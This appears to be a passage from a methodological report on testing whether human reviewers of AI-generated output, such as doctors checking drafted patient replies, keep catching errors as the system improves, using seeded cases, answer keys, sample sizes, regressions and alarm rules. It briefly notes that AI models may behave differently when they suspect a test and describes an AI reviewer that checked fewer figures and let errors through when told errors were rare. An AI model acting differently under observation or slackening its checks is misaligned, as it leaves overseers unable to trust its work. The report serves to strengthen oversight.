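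An overall catch rate reveals much less, so a company could publish it each year and show the cases only to an outside auditor. Chan and colleagues also suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. If reporting is voluntary, though, companies with good scores might publish them while others don't. Even an outside assessment may leave the public with little to check. Pistillo and colleagues say that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence in the most extensive one so far, which the research organisation METR carried out at Anthropic.

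Reviewers may also recognise the tests. Pistillo and colleagues concede that planted flaws probably overstate how often reviewers catch real ones, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. If the overstatement stayed constant, a company could still use the scores to detect a decline. But people who review only about 50 trajectories a week may remember unusual ones and discuss them with colleagues. Growing familiarity with the tests could then hide a real decline, as with the airport's threat images.

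## Building the case set and hiding it in the queue

Most of the studies described so far used cases with known answers, but they built and presented those cases in different ways.

| Study | Source of the true answer | Did reviewers know of the test? | Feedback | Share of cases with a target or error | Did the system's quality vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport projections (Buser and colleagues) | Software inserted the threat | Knew that projections occur, but not in which bags | After every projection | About 3% | No automated verdict |
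| Mammograms in the queue (Evans and colleagues) | Biopsy, or at least two clear years | Had agreed to take part, but not told which cases | Only on filing an abnormal report | About 1% | No |
| Gauges in a simulator (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Experimenters planned each failure | Yes | – | Two or seven failures in ten minutes | Yes |
| Job applications (Dell'Acqua) | Applicants' results in a mathematics test | No | On practice cases only | 0%, 15% or 25% wrong advice | Yes, between groups |
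| Fingerprint lists (Dror and colleagues) | Prints with a known match | No | None | Match in fewer than half of lists | No, only the order of candidates |
| Answers and programs (Wen and colleagues) | Readers with no time limit; a full set of software tests | Yes | – | About half | More persuasive, hardly more accurate |
| Coding tasks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Defects the researchers knew about | Knew of the study, but not of the defects | After the first three tasks | A third had a silent defect | No |

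A dash means that feedback was not part of the study's design.

No study in the table followed people at their ordinary work while an automated system improved. An organisation that wants to do this must keep the other conditions in the table steady. If it began telling reviewers about each miss halfway through, the catch rate might rise for that reason alone. The simplest policy is to give no feedback until a test period ends, because feedback also teaches reviewers what seeded cases look like. The organisation should also seed few enough cases that errors stay rare in the queue.

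### Answers that don't come from the system

Testers can plant an error in a correct output or collect errors the system made itself. Testers know the right answer when they plant the error, but it may not resemble the system's own errors. Collected errors are realistic, but their source can bias the sample. Reviewers have already caught the errors in the override log, so a test built from those would be too easy. Complaints cover only the errors that somebody noticed later. A random sample of finished cases, both approved and overridden, avoids this bias if experts examine every case closely.

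The experts should reach their verdicts without knowing what the reviewer decided. It helps if they have better evidence than the reviewer had, such as the biopsy results for the mammograms. But the error must be one that a careful reviewer could have found at the time, so a draft reply is not a fair test if the result that contradicts it arrived a week later.

AI models can suggest possible errors, but people should confirm them. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) discusses a project that used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to search published papers and announced 872 major errors. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey found the wording perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not count it as an error. If a tester had used the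 list as an answer key, a reviewer who rightly passed that paper would have been recorded as missing an error.

Mistakes in the answer key do more damage as the system improves. Suppose an expert examines 10,000 outputs, finds every real error and wrongly lists 1% of the correct outputs as errors. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of the real errors and wrongly flag 10% of the correct outputs.

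| Outputs with a real error | Real errors in the key | Correct outputs in the key by mistake | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 90 | 74% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 45% |

The reviewers are as good as before, but their measured catch rate has fallen sharply because half of the "errors" in the answer key are now correct outputs. If a second expert removes nine in ten of these mistaken entries, the measured catch rate at a 1% system error rate returns to 74%. Every alleged error therefore needs a second, independent check, especially when the system makes few errors.

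### Deciding which cases are hard

If a tester labels cases as hard because reviewers missed them last year, the reviewers will seem to improve. Suppose they catch 70% of 100 equally difficult errors, and the tester labels the 30 they missed as hard. Their catch rate on the hard cases is then zero by definition. If they see the same cases again with unchanged ability, they will catch about 21 of the 30. Even if their true catch rate had dropped to 50%, their score on the hard cases would rise from zero to 50%.

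A separate panel can avoid this. For example, ten doctors from another hospital could review the cases, and the tester could label an error as hard if at least three of them missed it. With so few doctors, some labels will be wrong, but the labels stay the same in every period, so they can't create a trend.

The tester could also use measurable features of the case, like the clutter in an airport X-ray. For a draft reply, the tester could record how many parts of the patient's file a doctor has to open to find the contradiction.

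One expert's opinion is less reliable. Robyn Birdwell, who chose the mammograms for Evans and colleagues, rated the difficulty of each one. Of the 15 cancers missed in the queue, every laboratory reader later found seven, and she rated six of those 4 or 5, apparently the top of her scale. At least one laboratory reader missed the other eight, and she rated only three of those 4 or 5. So the cancers she considered hardest were not the ones the laboratory readers found hardest, though 15 cases are too few to say much about her judgment.

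Whichever method testers choose, they should fix the labels before the first period starts.

### Correct cases that look wrong

The set also needs hard cases in which the output is correct. Suppose every seeded draft that mentions test results is wrong, and the correct seeded drafts are all about appointment times. A doctor who flags every draft that mentions test results would catch all of those errors and raise no false alarms, and so would seem to have excellent judgment without ever opening a patient's record.

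Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends building cases in pairs, each consisting of a verified case and a copy with exactly one fact changed. She developed the method to test chatbots on chemistry results, but it also suits human reviewers. For example, a draft might tell a patient that no test results are available yet. In one version of the patient's file that is true, and in the other a result arrived that morning. Only a doctor who checks the file can tell whether the draft is correct. Each doctor should see only one version, since seeing the second would reveal that the first was a test.

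Changing only one fact is difficult. Some of the altered cases in Lavinda's pilot differed from the original in more than one way, and she advises later studies to control the wording more strictly. The chatbot found three of the five planted changes when she neutrally asked it to evaluate the results, and the other two after she said that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. The pilot was a demonstration with six conversations, but human reviewers might also respond to such a hint, so a seeded case should reach them with the same instructions as any other.

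### What stays the same and what changes

If reviewers catch 75% of the errors in the anchor set one year and 60% the next, the drop can't be due to harder cases, because the cases are the same. But the anchor set doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors that the system has only recently begun to make. They could keep catching 75% of the old errors while missing most of the new ones.

The refreshed set covers those new errors. But if the catch rate on it falls from 75% to 60%, testers can't tell from this set alone whether the errors have become harder to see or the reviewers have become worse at finding them. Testers can keep part of each refreshed set and reuse it the following year as a new anchor.

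Anchor cases may also become easier to spot over time, because a stilted draft from an old version can stand out in a queue of fluent ones. A reviewer could then recognise it as a test or read it more carefully. The testers could keep the error and rewrite the rest of the draft in the current style, but that would make it a different case.

Small changes of this kind can matter a lot. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress tests samples of pupils to track how well they read. In 1986, the scores of 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped so sharply since 1984 that the organisers doubted the result. They had kept many of the same questions but changed their order, the material around them and the time pupils had.

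In 1988, the organisers gave one random group of pupils the questions in the 1984 format and another group the 1986 format. The new format accounted for much of the apparent decline. Albert Beaton, who investigated the anomaly with Rebecca Zwick, advised against changing the measure when measuring change.

Anything the reviewer sees can affect the catch rate on seeded cases. A new screen layout, a new confidence score beside each draft or a different time of day could change the rate even if the errors are identical. These changes may be part of the improvement the organisation wants to study, and some are unavoidable. But if the organisation has to change the layout for another reason, it can copy the 1988 experiment by giving a random half of its reviewers the new layout for a few weeks while the others keep the old one. The difference in catch rate between the two halves estimates how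 much the layout affects the scores.

### More than one kind of error

Reviewers may handle one kind of error well and another badly. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers on marks that were either too harsh or too lenient. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was. Half of the teachers learned that a colleague had suggested the mark, and half that an AI had.

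The teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far it was from the deserved mark, on average.

| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error uncorrected if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error when they thought the mark came from a colleague. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +0.4), so an effect of 0.3 points is possible there too. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

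The experiment needed both lenient and harsh marks. Teachers treated an AI's errors differently from a colleague's only when the suggested mark was harsh, but they made larger errors when it was lenient, whoever had suggested it. The experiment was a survey with one exercise per teacher, and the list made the right mark easy to work out. Real marking is less clear-cut, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

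A hospital should seed the queue with drafts that wrongly reassure patients, drafts that wrongly alarm them, and drafts that leave out something important. Experts can list the kinds of error from an audit of the current version's output. They should add any very harmful kind that the audit didn't find, since a random sample may not contain a rare error. Testers should report the catch rate for each kind. If they also want a single average, they should keep each kind's weight the same from year to year, or the average may change just because the mix of errors did.

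### What counts as a catch

Testers also need to decide what counts as catching an error. In a 2008 study, researchers added errors to three published reports of medical trials and sent them to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, 607 reviewers took part, and the researchers had removed the authors' names and other identifying details. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review. On average, the reviewers reported only 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors.

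A reviewer may miss errors because they stop after finding one fatal flaw. The Polish news site Geekweek points out that nobody had asked the reviewers to list every error. Suppose a reviewer could recognise all nine errors but always stops after three, because those are enough to reject the paper. That reviewer would catch 33% of the errors but 100% of the bad papers. If a heavier workload then made the reviewer stop after two, the share of errors caught would fall to 22%, but the share of bad papers caught would stay the same.

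The right score depends on what happens after the review. If a single flag sends the whole output back, the organisation should measure the share of bad cases flagged. If it fixes only the errors the reviewer lists, it should count individual errors.

Planting one error in each case avoids most of this ambiguity and makes the cases more like the output of a good system. But reviewers should still have to say what is wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects a trial because it was too small would get credit for catching a flaw in the randomisation that they missed. Testers should record separately whether the reviewer fixed the error. In one of Lavinda's conversations, the chatbot flagged that the units were wrong but still gave the wrong conclusion.

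In 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models the papers from 2008. Geekweek reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models also benefited from reporting standards not yet widely used in 2008.

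The models might also have learned the answers, since the original papers and the 2008 study had been public for years. Rust's team therefore repeated the test with 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended, and cut off the models' internet access. The best score was 99%, so memory probably doesn't explain the high scores on the old papers.

In the Russian news report *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, Гоменюк (2026) explains that two language models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key without knowing who had written them. Anthropic developed both graders and the top scorer. The graders might recognise a point more easily when another Anthropic model makes it, so it would help to have people grade a sample of the same reviews.

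The models also reported problems in 14% to 29% of cases without planted errors. The most common complaint, that a paper's conclusions went further than its results, may well have been true. A case can't be assumed correct just because the paper was published or a doctor once approved the draft reply.

If testers take anchor cases from a public collection, reviewers may have already seen them. Reviewers who use an AI critic may also leak the cases to an outside company, whose next model might learn them. The organisation should therefore keep its cases private and check what its AI tools are allowed to store.

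### Blind cases at a forensic laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for the city's police, has tested its staff with disguised cases since 2015. The tests cover several kinds of work, including blood analysis, illegal drugs, firearms and fingerprints. The laboratory's quality division prepares the evidence, so it knows the right result. Before starting, it studied how real evidence of each kind arrives, and it submits the test cases in the same way. Analysts normally receive police requests through case managers instead of directly from the sender, which makes the disguise easier.

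In 2020, Hundl and colleagues at the laboratory reported that it had submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. Staff had completed 901, and analysts had identified 51 of those, about 6%, as tests.

That figure counts only the tests that analysts were known to have spotted, and they may have suspected others without saying so. It would also help to know how often they suspected that real cases were tests. If they suspected 6% of real cases too, they couldn't tell tests from real work at all. An organisation can find this out by asking reviewers to report any case they think is a test and counting both right and wrong guesses.

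If reviewers recognised 6% of the tests, the scores would change little. Suppose they catch 70% of errors normally and 100% when they recognise a test. The measured catch rate would then be 72%. But if reviewers learn to recognise 30% of the tests while their true catch rate drops to 60%, the measured rate will still be 72%. So testers need to track recognition over time as closely as the catch rate.

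Test cases have to look real even when a reviewer examines them closely. A doctor who opens an invented patient's file and finds no earlier visits will probably guess that the case is fake. In the study by Evans and colleagues, 46% of the cases included earlier mammograms for comparison. Before adding test cases to the queue, testers can mix some with real ones and ask a few colleagues who won't take part in the test to pick out the fakes.

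Blind cases can also show which part of a process failed. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley studied 144 of Houston's blind fingerprint cases, which contained 376 prints. When the true source was in the database, the software's list of candidates included it for only about 42% of the prints searched. The examiners made no false identifications, though they made other errors. Anyone judging the examiners by a single score for the laboratory would have blamed them for missing matches that the software never showed them.

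Such a programme mainly requires staff time. The quality division has to prepare convincing evidence and paperwork for each case, and the analysts then work on it as they would a real one. If one case in twenty is a test, tests take up about a twentieth of the analysts' time. Draft replies require much less work, because a tester can alter a sentence in minutes and a doctor can review the result almost as fast. Most of the work there is having experts verify the answers.

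### Memory of earlier cases

An anchor set has to stay the same, but reviewers may remember its cases. Evans and colleagues got essentially the same results when they left out laboratory readings of cases that the same radiologist had already seen in the queue. They cite evidence that radiologists are unlikely to remember cases they reread. But a doctor might remember a strange message for years, unlike a mammogram that looks much like thousands of others.

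Testers can avoid repeats by dividing both the cases and the reviewers into groups. This example has 60 anchor cases and three randomly chosen groups of doctors.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 |
| Group B | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 | Cases 1–20 |
| Group C | Cases 41–60 | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 |

Together, the doctors review all 60 cases every year, but no doctor sees the same case twice. After the third year, the testers need new cases. The plan doesn't stop doctors from telling each other about a case, so the testers should retire any case that doctors start discussing. The plan also gives each doctor fewer cases, which matters mainly for judging individuals.

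### Removing seeded cases before they cause harm

A missed error in a seeded case must not take effect. For draft replies, the hospital's software could intercept the message after the doctor presses "send" as usual, without showing anything that would reveal the test.

Correctly flagged cases can cause harm as well. A doctor who notices a dangerous result in an invented patient's file might phone a specialist or use up an emergency appointment. Someone outside the reviewing team should keep a list of all active seeded cases and be able to stop a test immediately. That person can also check each day that the hospital has removed every finished case from its records, so invented patients don't end up in its statistics or bills.

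Seeded cases take time that reviewers would otherwise spend on real ones. The hospital can pause the tests during an emergency, but it should follow a rule set in advance. If it paused them whenever the inbox was full, it would measure its doctors only on less busy days.

### Consent and the use of scores

Reviewers can agree to hidden tests without knowing which cases are tests. All 14 radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the plan. An employer could similarly tell staff that tests will occur over the next two years, what it will record and who will see the results.

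Such an announcement may change how people work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified samples with help from a biased AI. Afterwards, 93% of those told about possible AI errors said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. These are self-reports, so the informed group may not have caught more errors. But if an announcement makes reviewers more careful for a while, their catch rate will fall as the effect wears off, which could look like the decline the test is meant to detect. The organisation should therefore announce the tests well before it starts counting results.

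Relying on volunteers would also be risky, because people who volunteer to test an AI system may be unusually comfortable with it. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were confident with technology but not on those who were less confident, though the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

Pay and discipline should not depend on a handful of seeded cases. The airport data showed that fair decisions about an individual take hundreds of projections, far more than most organisations will seed for each reviewer. Staff who fear punishment also have a reason to hunt for the tests or to flag anything doubtful. An employer can reduce both risks by reporting scores only for whole teams and by promising this before the tests begin.

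Reviewers should also be able to see their test cases after the test period and challenge the answer key. Some challenges will show that the key is wrong, and the testers can then correct it and rescore everyone who saw that case, including in earlier years.

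## Scoring over time: how many cases, which comparisons, which causes

This hospital group and its figures are invented. Its 20 doctors check 10,000 draft replies a month, 500 each. In the first half of the year, the drafting software makes 40 harmful errors a month. The group then switches to a new version, which makes 10 a month. Every month, testers add 100 erroneous drafts and 100 correct ones to the queue to find out whether the doctors catch a smaller share of errors after the switch.

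In the first half-year, all the seeded errors resemble the old version's errors. Testers pick half of them at random as the anchor set and reuse those in the second half-year, giving each one to a different doctor. The other seeded errors in the second half-year are a refreshed set that resembles the new version's errors. Most of the refreshed set will have to be imitations, because experts would need to read about 300,000 drafts to find 300 of the new version's real errors.

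### How precise the scores are

In the breast-screening experiment, radiologists missed 15 of 50 seeded cancers, or 30%. With 50 other cancers of the same difficulty, they might have missed 11 or 20. The score therefore needs a confidence interval, a range of true miss rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a share p of n cases, a standard formula for the 95% interval is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

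For 15 misses in 50 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 19% to 44%. If the hospital's doctors catch 80 of a month's 100 seeded errors, the interval for their catch rate is 71% to 87%. For a single doctor who catches four of five, it is 38% to 96%.

Comparing two periods takes more cases. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, the number of seeded errors needed in each period is

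n = ( 1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a change when there was none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 293 seeded errors per period, which take three months to collect. To detect a fall to 75%, it needs about 1,094 per period, which take eleven months.

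This formula treats every answer as independent, which is wrong if several doctors see the same error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the score) was 1.34 points, but treating the questions as independent would have given 0.44. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for scoring language models, includes a correction for this.

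Suppose the hospital gives each seeded error to five doctors, and two doctors' results on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. If it uses different errors in each period, it has to multiply the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of doctors per error and ρ is the correlation. That gives a factor of 2.2, so the hospital needs about 645 answers per period instead of 293.

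Using the same errors in both periods reduces the number of answers needed, because a hard error lowers both scores and its difficulty cancels out when they are compared. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. With a correlation of 0.3, about 205 answers per period are enough, whether they come from 205 errors or from 41 errors seen by five doctors each. However, a result from 41 errors may not hold for other errors of the same kind.

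Using the same doctors in both periods also removes the effect of lasting differences between them. But some doctors may get worse while others don't. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average change among 20 doctors estimates the average for doctors in general with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, however many cases each one sees.

### How many errors to seed

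Seeding more errors makes the scores more precise but also makes errors less rare. The table shows this trade-off for the new version, which makes 10 real errors a month.

| Seeded errors a month | Share of drafts with an error | Months to collect 293 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 10 | 0.2% | 29 |
| 30 | 0.4% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 3 |
| 300 | 2.9% | 1 |

With 100 seeded errors a month, doctors see about eleven times as many errors as they would otherwise, so their score may overstate their ordinary vigilance. Under the threshold formula from the discussion of breast screening, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 3 who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would catch 94% of errors with the seeding and 77% without it. The effect on real reviewers is probably smaller, since the radiologists' threshold moved far less than the formula predicts.

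Withholding feedback may not prevent this. Becker and colleagues also tested why extra targets helped students find rare ones. The results suggest that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, not because the students got feedback.

Exam boards can seed much more freely, because every exam answer needs a mark and hidden ones don't make a rare event more common. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, in *Marking consistency metrics*, analysed data from four boards that hide answers already marked by senior examiners among the answers each examiner marks on screen. Hidden answers typically make up about 5% of those an examiner marks. Marking consistency seemed to stay about the same between 2013 and 2017. Rhead and colleagues warn that examiners may remember the right marks from earlier feedback, and that a board could improve its figures by hiding only answers that are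 easy to mark.

The hospital could seed fewer errors and pool the results of several months, as Hofer and Schwaninger recommend for airports. With 30 seeded errors a month, only 0.4% of drafts would contain an error. But each period would have to last ten months, and a decline lasting a few weeks would hardly affect the average.

The hospital can also vary the seeding rate. Suppose half of the doctors, chosen at random, get two seeded errors a month and the other half get eight. If the first group catches 76% and the second 82%, seeding probably raises the score, and the hospital can estimate what the catch rate would be without seeding. The estimate is about 74% if the catch rate rises linearly with the share of drafts that contain errors, and about 68% if it rises by the same amount each time that share doubles. Confirming a six-point difference with 20 doctors would take about three years,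 so this method is better suited to a large group of hospitals.

As at an airport, seeding a constant number of errors hides part of the system's improvement from reviewers. The software's own errors fall fourfold, but the share of drafts in the queue that contain errors falls only from 1.4% to 1.1%. Cutting the seeded errors from 100 a month to 25 at the switch would make that share fall fourfold too, but collecting 300 of them would then take a year. The hospital in the example seeds 100 a month throughout, so its scores may understate how much reviewers get worse as the software improves.

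### A regression for the scores

The two half-years may differ in other ways, such as which doctors were on leave. A logistic regression can account for several differences at once. It estimates the probability p that a particular doctor catches a particular seeded error:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = baseline + doctor + case + period + version

The left side is the log-odds of a catch, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises with p.

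| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The log-odds for an average doctor and an average error in the first month, with the old version |
| Doctor | How much better or worse this doctor is than average |
| Case | How much easier or harder this error is than average |
| Period | Whatever affected all doctors that month, such as a winter rush |
| Version | The difference between working with the new version and the old one |

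Suppose the version term is −0.54. A doctor who catches 80% of errors with the old version has log-odds of 1.39. With the new version, the log-odds fall to 0.85, a catch rate of 70%. For a doctor who starts at 90%, the same term lowers the catch rate to 84%.

Each doctor sees only about 30 seeded errors in half a year, too few to estimate each doctor's term precisely. Analysts therefore usually treat these terms as random effects, which means they assume that the doctors' abilities follow a bell curve. This assumption pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Analysts can treat the terms for the cases the same way.

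The case term matters because difficulty can have a much larger effect than anything else in the model. Buser and colleagues analyzed the airport's covert tests with a similar regression, which allowed for several tests of the same screener. The odds of finding the item were about an eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million mammogram readings in Norway, using random effects for radiologists. They included reading time only in an additional model, to explore whether it explained the effect they were studying. The hospital should also leave review time out of its main model. If the new version leads doctors to hurry and therefore miss errors, adjusting for review time would hide part of the harm.

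Only the anchor cases provide direct evidence about the version term, because no doctor saw the refreshed cases while using the old version. If everyone switches on the same day, the regression can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of the period. To separate them, some doctors have to use the old version while others use the new one.

The analyst can also account for false alarms by fitting the model to all the seeded drafts, correct and erroneous, with "flagged" as the outcome and a term for whether the draft contains an error. In a probit regression, which uses the bell curve instead of log-odds, the coefficient on that term is d′.

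### Weaker checking, lost skill or harder errors

If the catch rate falls, the hospital needs to know whether doctors are checking less carefully, have lost skill, or face errors that are harder to see. Three scores can help separate these causes. The first two come from the anchor cases, which the hospital both seeds in the queue and uses in an announced test. In the test, doctors have plenty of time and get no help from the software, such as highlighted passages. No doctor sees the same case twice.

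| | Old version | New version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor cases in the queue | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Anchor cases in the announced test | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Refreshed cases in the queue | 80% | 58% | 22 points |

The doctors' score on the announced test fell by 4 points, which the hospital attributes to lost skill. Their score on the same kind of cases in the queue, the anchor cases, fell by 10 points. The extra 6-point drop suggests that doctors are checking less carefully at work. The catch rate on refreshed cases fell by 22 points, 12 more than on the anchor cases, which suggests that the new version's errors are harder to catch.

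This split is right only if doctors try equally hard in both announced tests and lost skill lowers scores by as many points in the queue as in the test. The anchor cases must also stay equally well hidden, and the queue's layout and the help available there must not change.

The hospital could instead assume that the catch rate in the queue equals the share of drafts doctors check properly multiplied by their score in the announced test. Lost skill would then account for 3.6 points and weaker checking for 6.4, almost the same as before.

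Chance is a bigger problem. Each score comes from about 300 answers, so its margin of error is wide even if the answers are independent.

| Cause | Estimated effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 4 points | ±5 |
| Weaker checking | 6 points | ±9 |
| Harder errors | 12 points | ±8 |

The hospital can be fairly confident only that the new errors are harder to catch. It would need nearly 1,300 answers for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point drop caused by weaker checking, or somewhat fewer if it used the same cases each time. An organisation with a few dozen reviewers may be able to detect a decline long before it can identify the cause.

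The new errors could also be "harder" in either of two ways. Even a careful doctor may be unable to recognise them, or doctors may miss them because they skip the relevant part of the record on a busy day. The hospital could find out which by including refreshed cases in the announced test. If doctors catch 86% of those too, more time per draft or a better display of the record would probably help. If they catch only 60%, they may need training or better evidence.

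False alarms can show how checking has weakened. Suppose doctors wrongly flagged 5% of correct drafts with the old version and 3% with the new one. Their d′ on the anchor cases then barely changed, from 2.5 to 2.4. If d′ had stayed the same, the higher threshold for flagging alone would have lowered their catch rate from 80% to about 73%. Most of the 10-point fall could therefore come from greater reluctance to flag.

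### Whether the new version is to blame

Even a clear fall in scores after the switch does not show that the new version caused it. Perhaps the second half-year included a flu epidemic, or two of the best doctors retired. The Polish colonoscopy study, which compared clinics before and after they introduced AI, had the same weakness. Several months of earlier scores would show whether the decline had already begun, but would not rule out another cause that arose around the time of the switch.

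The best solution is to assign the versions at random. For example, ten of twenty doctors, chosen at random, could get the new version in July while the other ten keep the old one until the end of the year.

| | First half-year | Second half-year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who switch | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Doctors who keep the old version | 80% | 77% | −3 points |

The doctors who kept the old version also got slightly worse, so something else probably accounts for about 3 of the 10 points. The remaining 7 points are the estimated effect of the new version. But with 150 anchor answers in each cell of the table, the margin of error is about 13 points. The hospital would need about four times as many answers to reduce that margin to 7 points.

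The hospital could also randomly assign a version to write each draft, so that every doctor sees both. It could then compare the two versions' errors more precisely, because each doctor would be compared with themselves. But it could not tell whether doctors become less vigilant with a better system, because they would all be working with the same mix of both versions.

If every doctor will eventually get the new version, the hospital can introduce it in stages and draw lots for the order. In this example, the hospital has four teams of five doctors.

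| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Team B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Team C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Team D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The new version is the likely cause if each team's catch rate falls shortly after its own switch, but not if all four teams get worse in October. The regression should include the time since each team switched, because reviewers may lose skill gradually. Doctors should stay in their teams, or some will work with both versions.

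Four teams can switch in only 24 different orders, so even a perfect match between the results and the actual order would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck. A staggered rollout therefore works much better with a dozen teams. Teams that wait also keep getting more errors from the old version, but making them wait is easier to justify if the hospital doesn't have enough trainers to switch everyone at once.

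A randomised comparison measures the effect of the whole change, including rarer errors, smoother writing and any new layout. To test whether rarity matters, the hospital could give some of the new version's users enough extra seeded errors to replace those the software no longer makes. If those doctors catch a larger share of errors than the new version's other users, rarity is at least part of the cause.

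Testers could also vary only what reviewers believe about the system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, did this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The same experiment would work with human reviewers, though this result isn't evidence about them.

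### An alarm rule set in advance

The hospital should decide in advance what score triggers an alarm and what happens next. If it looks at the scores every month and only then decides which drops are worrying, it will find reasons to ignore some and overreact to others.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress re-scores old answers to check whether its markers have become stricter or more lenient. According to *t statistics*, a page by NCES, the government agency that runs the assessment, a supervisor divides the average difference between old and new scores by its standard error. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, the markers have to stop until their trainer and supervisor have agreed on a plan.

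NCES estimates that when nothing is wrong, about 15% of these checks still raise an alarm with many answers. That may be acceptable if the usual response to an alarm is to discuss a few answers. But at that rate, twelve independent monthly checks would have an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

The hospital can calculate how different rules would perform. The table assumes 100 independent seeded errors a month and a catch rate that falls suddenly from its normal 80% to 70%.

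| Alarm if doctors miss at least | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm within three months of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 errors | 9% | 67% | Over 99% |
| 29 errors | 2% | 22% | 95% |
| 31 errors | 0.6% | 7% | 83% |

The middle rule seems reasonable if an alarm leads to an investigation. If an alarm led to switching off the software, the hospital might prefer the strictest rule. It could also add a separate rule to review every case in which a reviewer misses a very dangerous error.

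English exam boards apply their rules to individual examiners. *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains that an examiner whose mark on a hidden answer is far from the agreed mark may have to stop marking and retrain. The boards can do this because each examiner marks many hidden answers. Each of the hospital's doctors sees only five seeded errors a month. A doctor with a true catch rate of 80% would miss two or more in about a quarter of months, so the hospital should apply its alarm rule to the whole group.

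Testers can also cause a false alarm by choosing old cases according to how reviewers judged them. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the usual test can make markers appear stricter, more lenient or unchanged depending only on which old answers the organisers selected.

Suppose doctors flag 20% of a group of borderline drafts, more or less at random, and do the same a year later. If testers pick 50 drafts that doctors flagged the first time and 50 that they passed, the flag rate for this set will seem to drop from 50% to 20%, even though the doctors haven't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing the later scores with a second marker's scores from the original period. Here, a second doctor in the first year would also have flagged only about 20% of the 50 flagged drafts.

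### What to report

The hospital should report the catch rate together with the false alarm rate and the number of real errors that got through. It can't count the errors that got through directly, but it can estimate them. If doctors caught C real errors and their catch rate is H, the number they missed is about

C × (1 − H) / H

In the second half-year, experts confirm that doctors caught 35 real errors. With a catch rate of 58% on the refreshed cases, about 25 others got through. Given the margin of error on the catch rate alone, the number missed could be from 20 to 32. The estimate also assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones.

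| | Old version, six months | New version, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 240 | 60 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 58% |
| Errors that got through | 48 | 25 |
| Errors that got through and could cause serious harm | 4 | 6 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 3% |
| False alarms | About 3,000 | About 1,800 |

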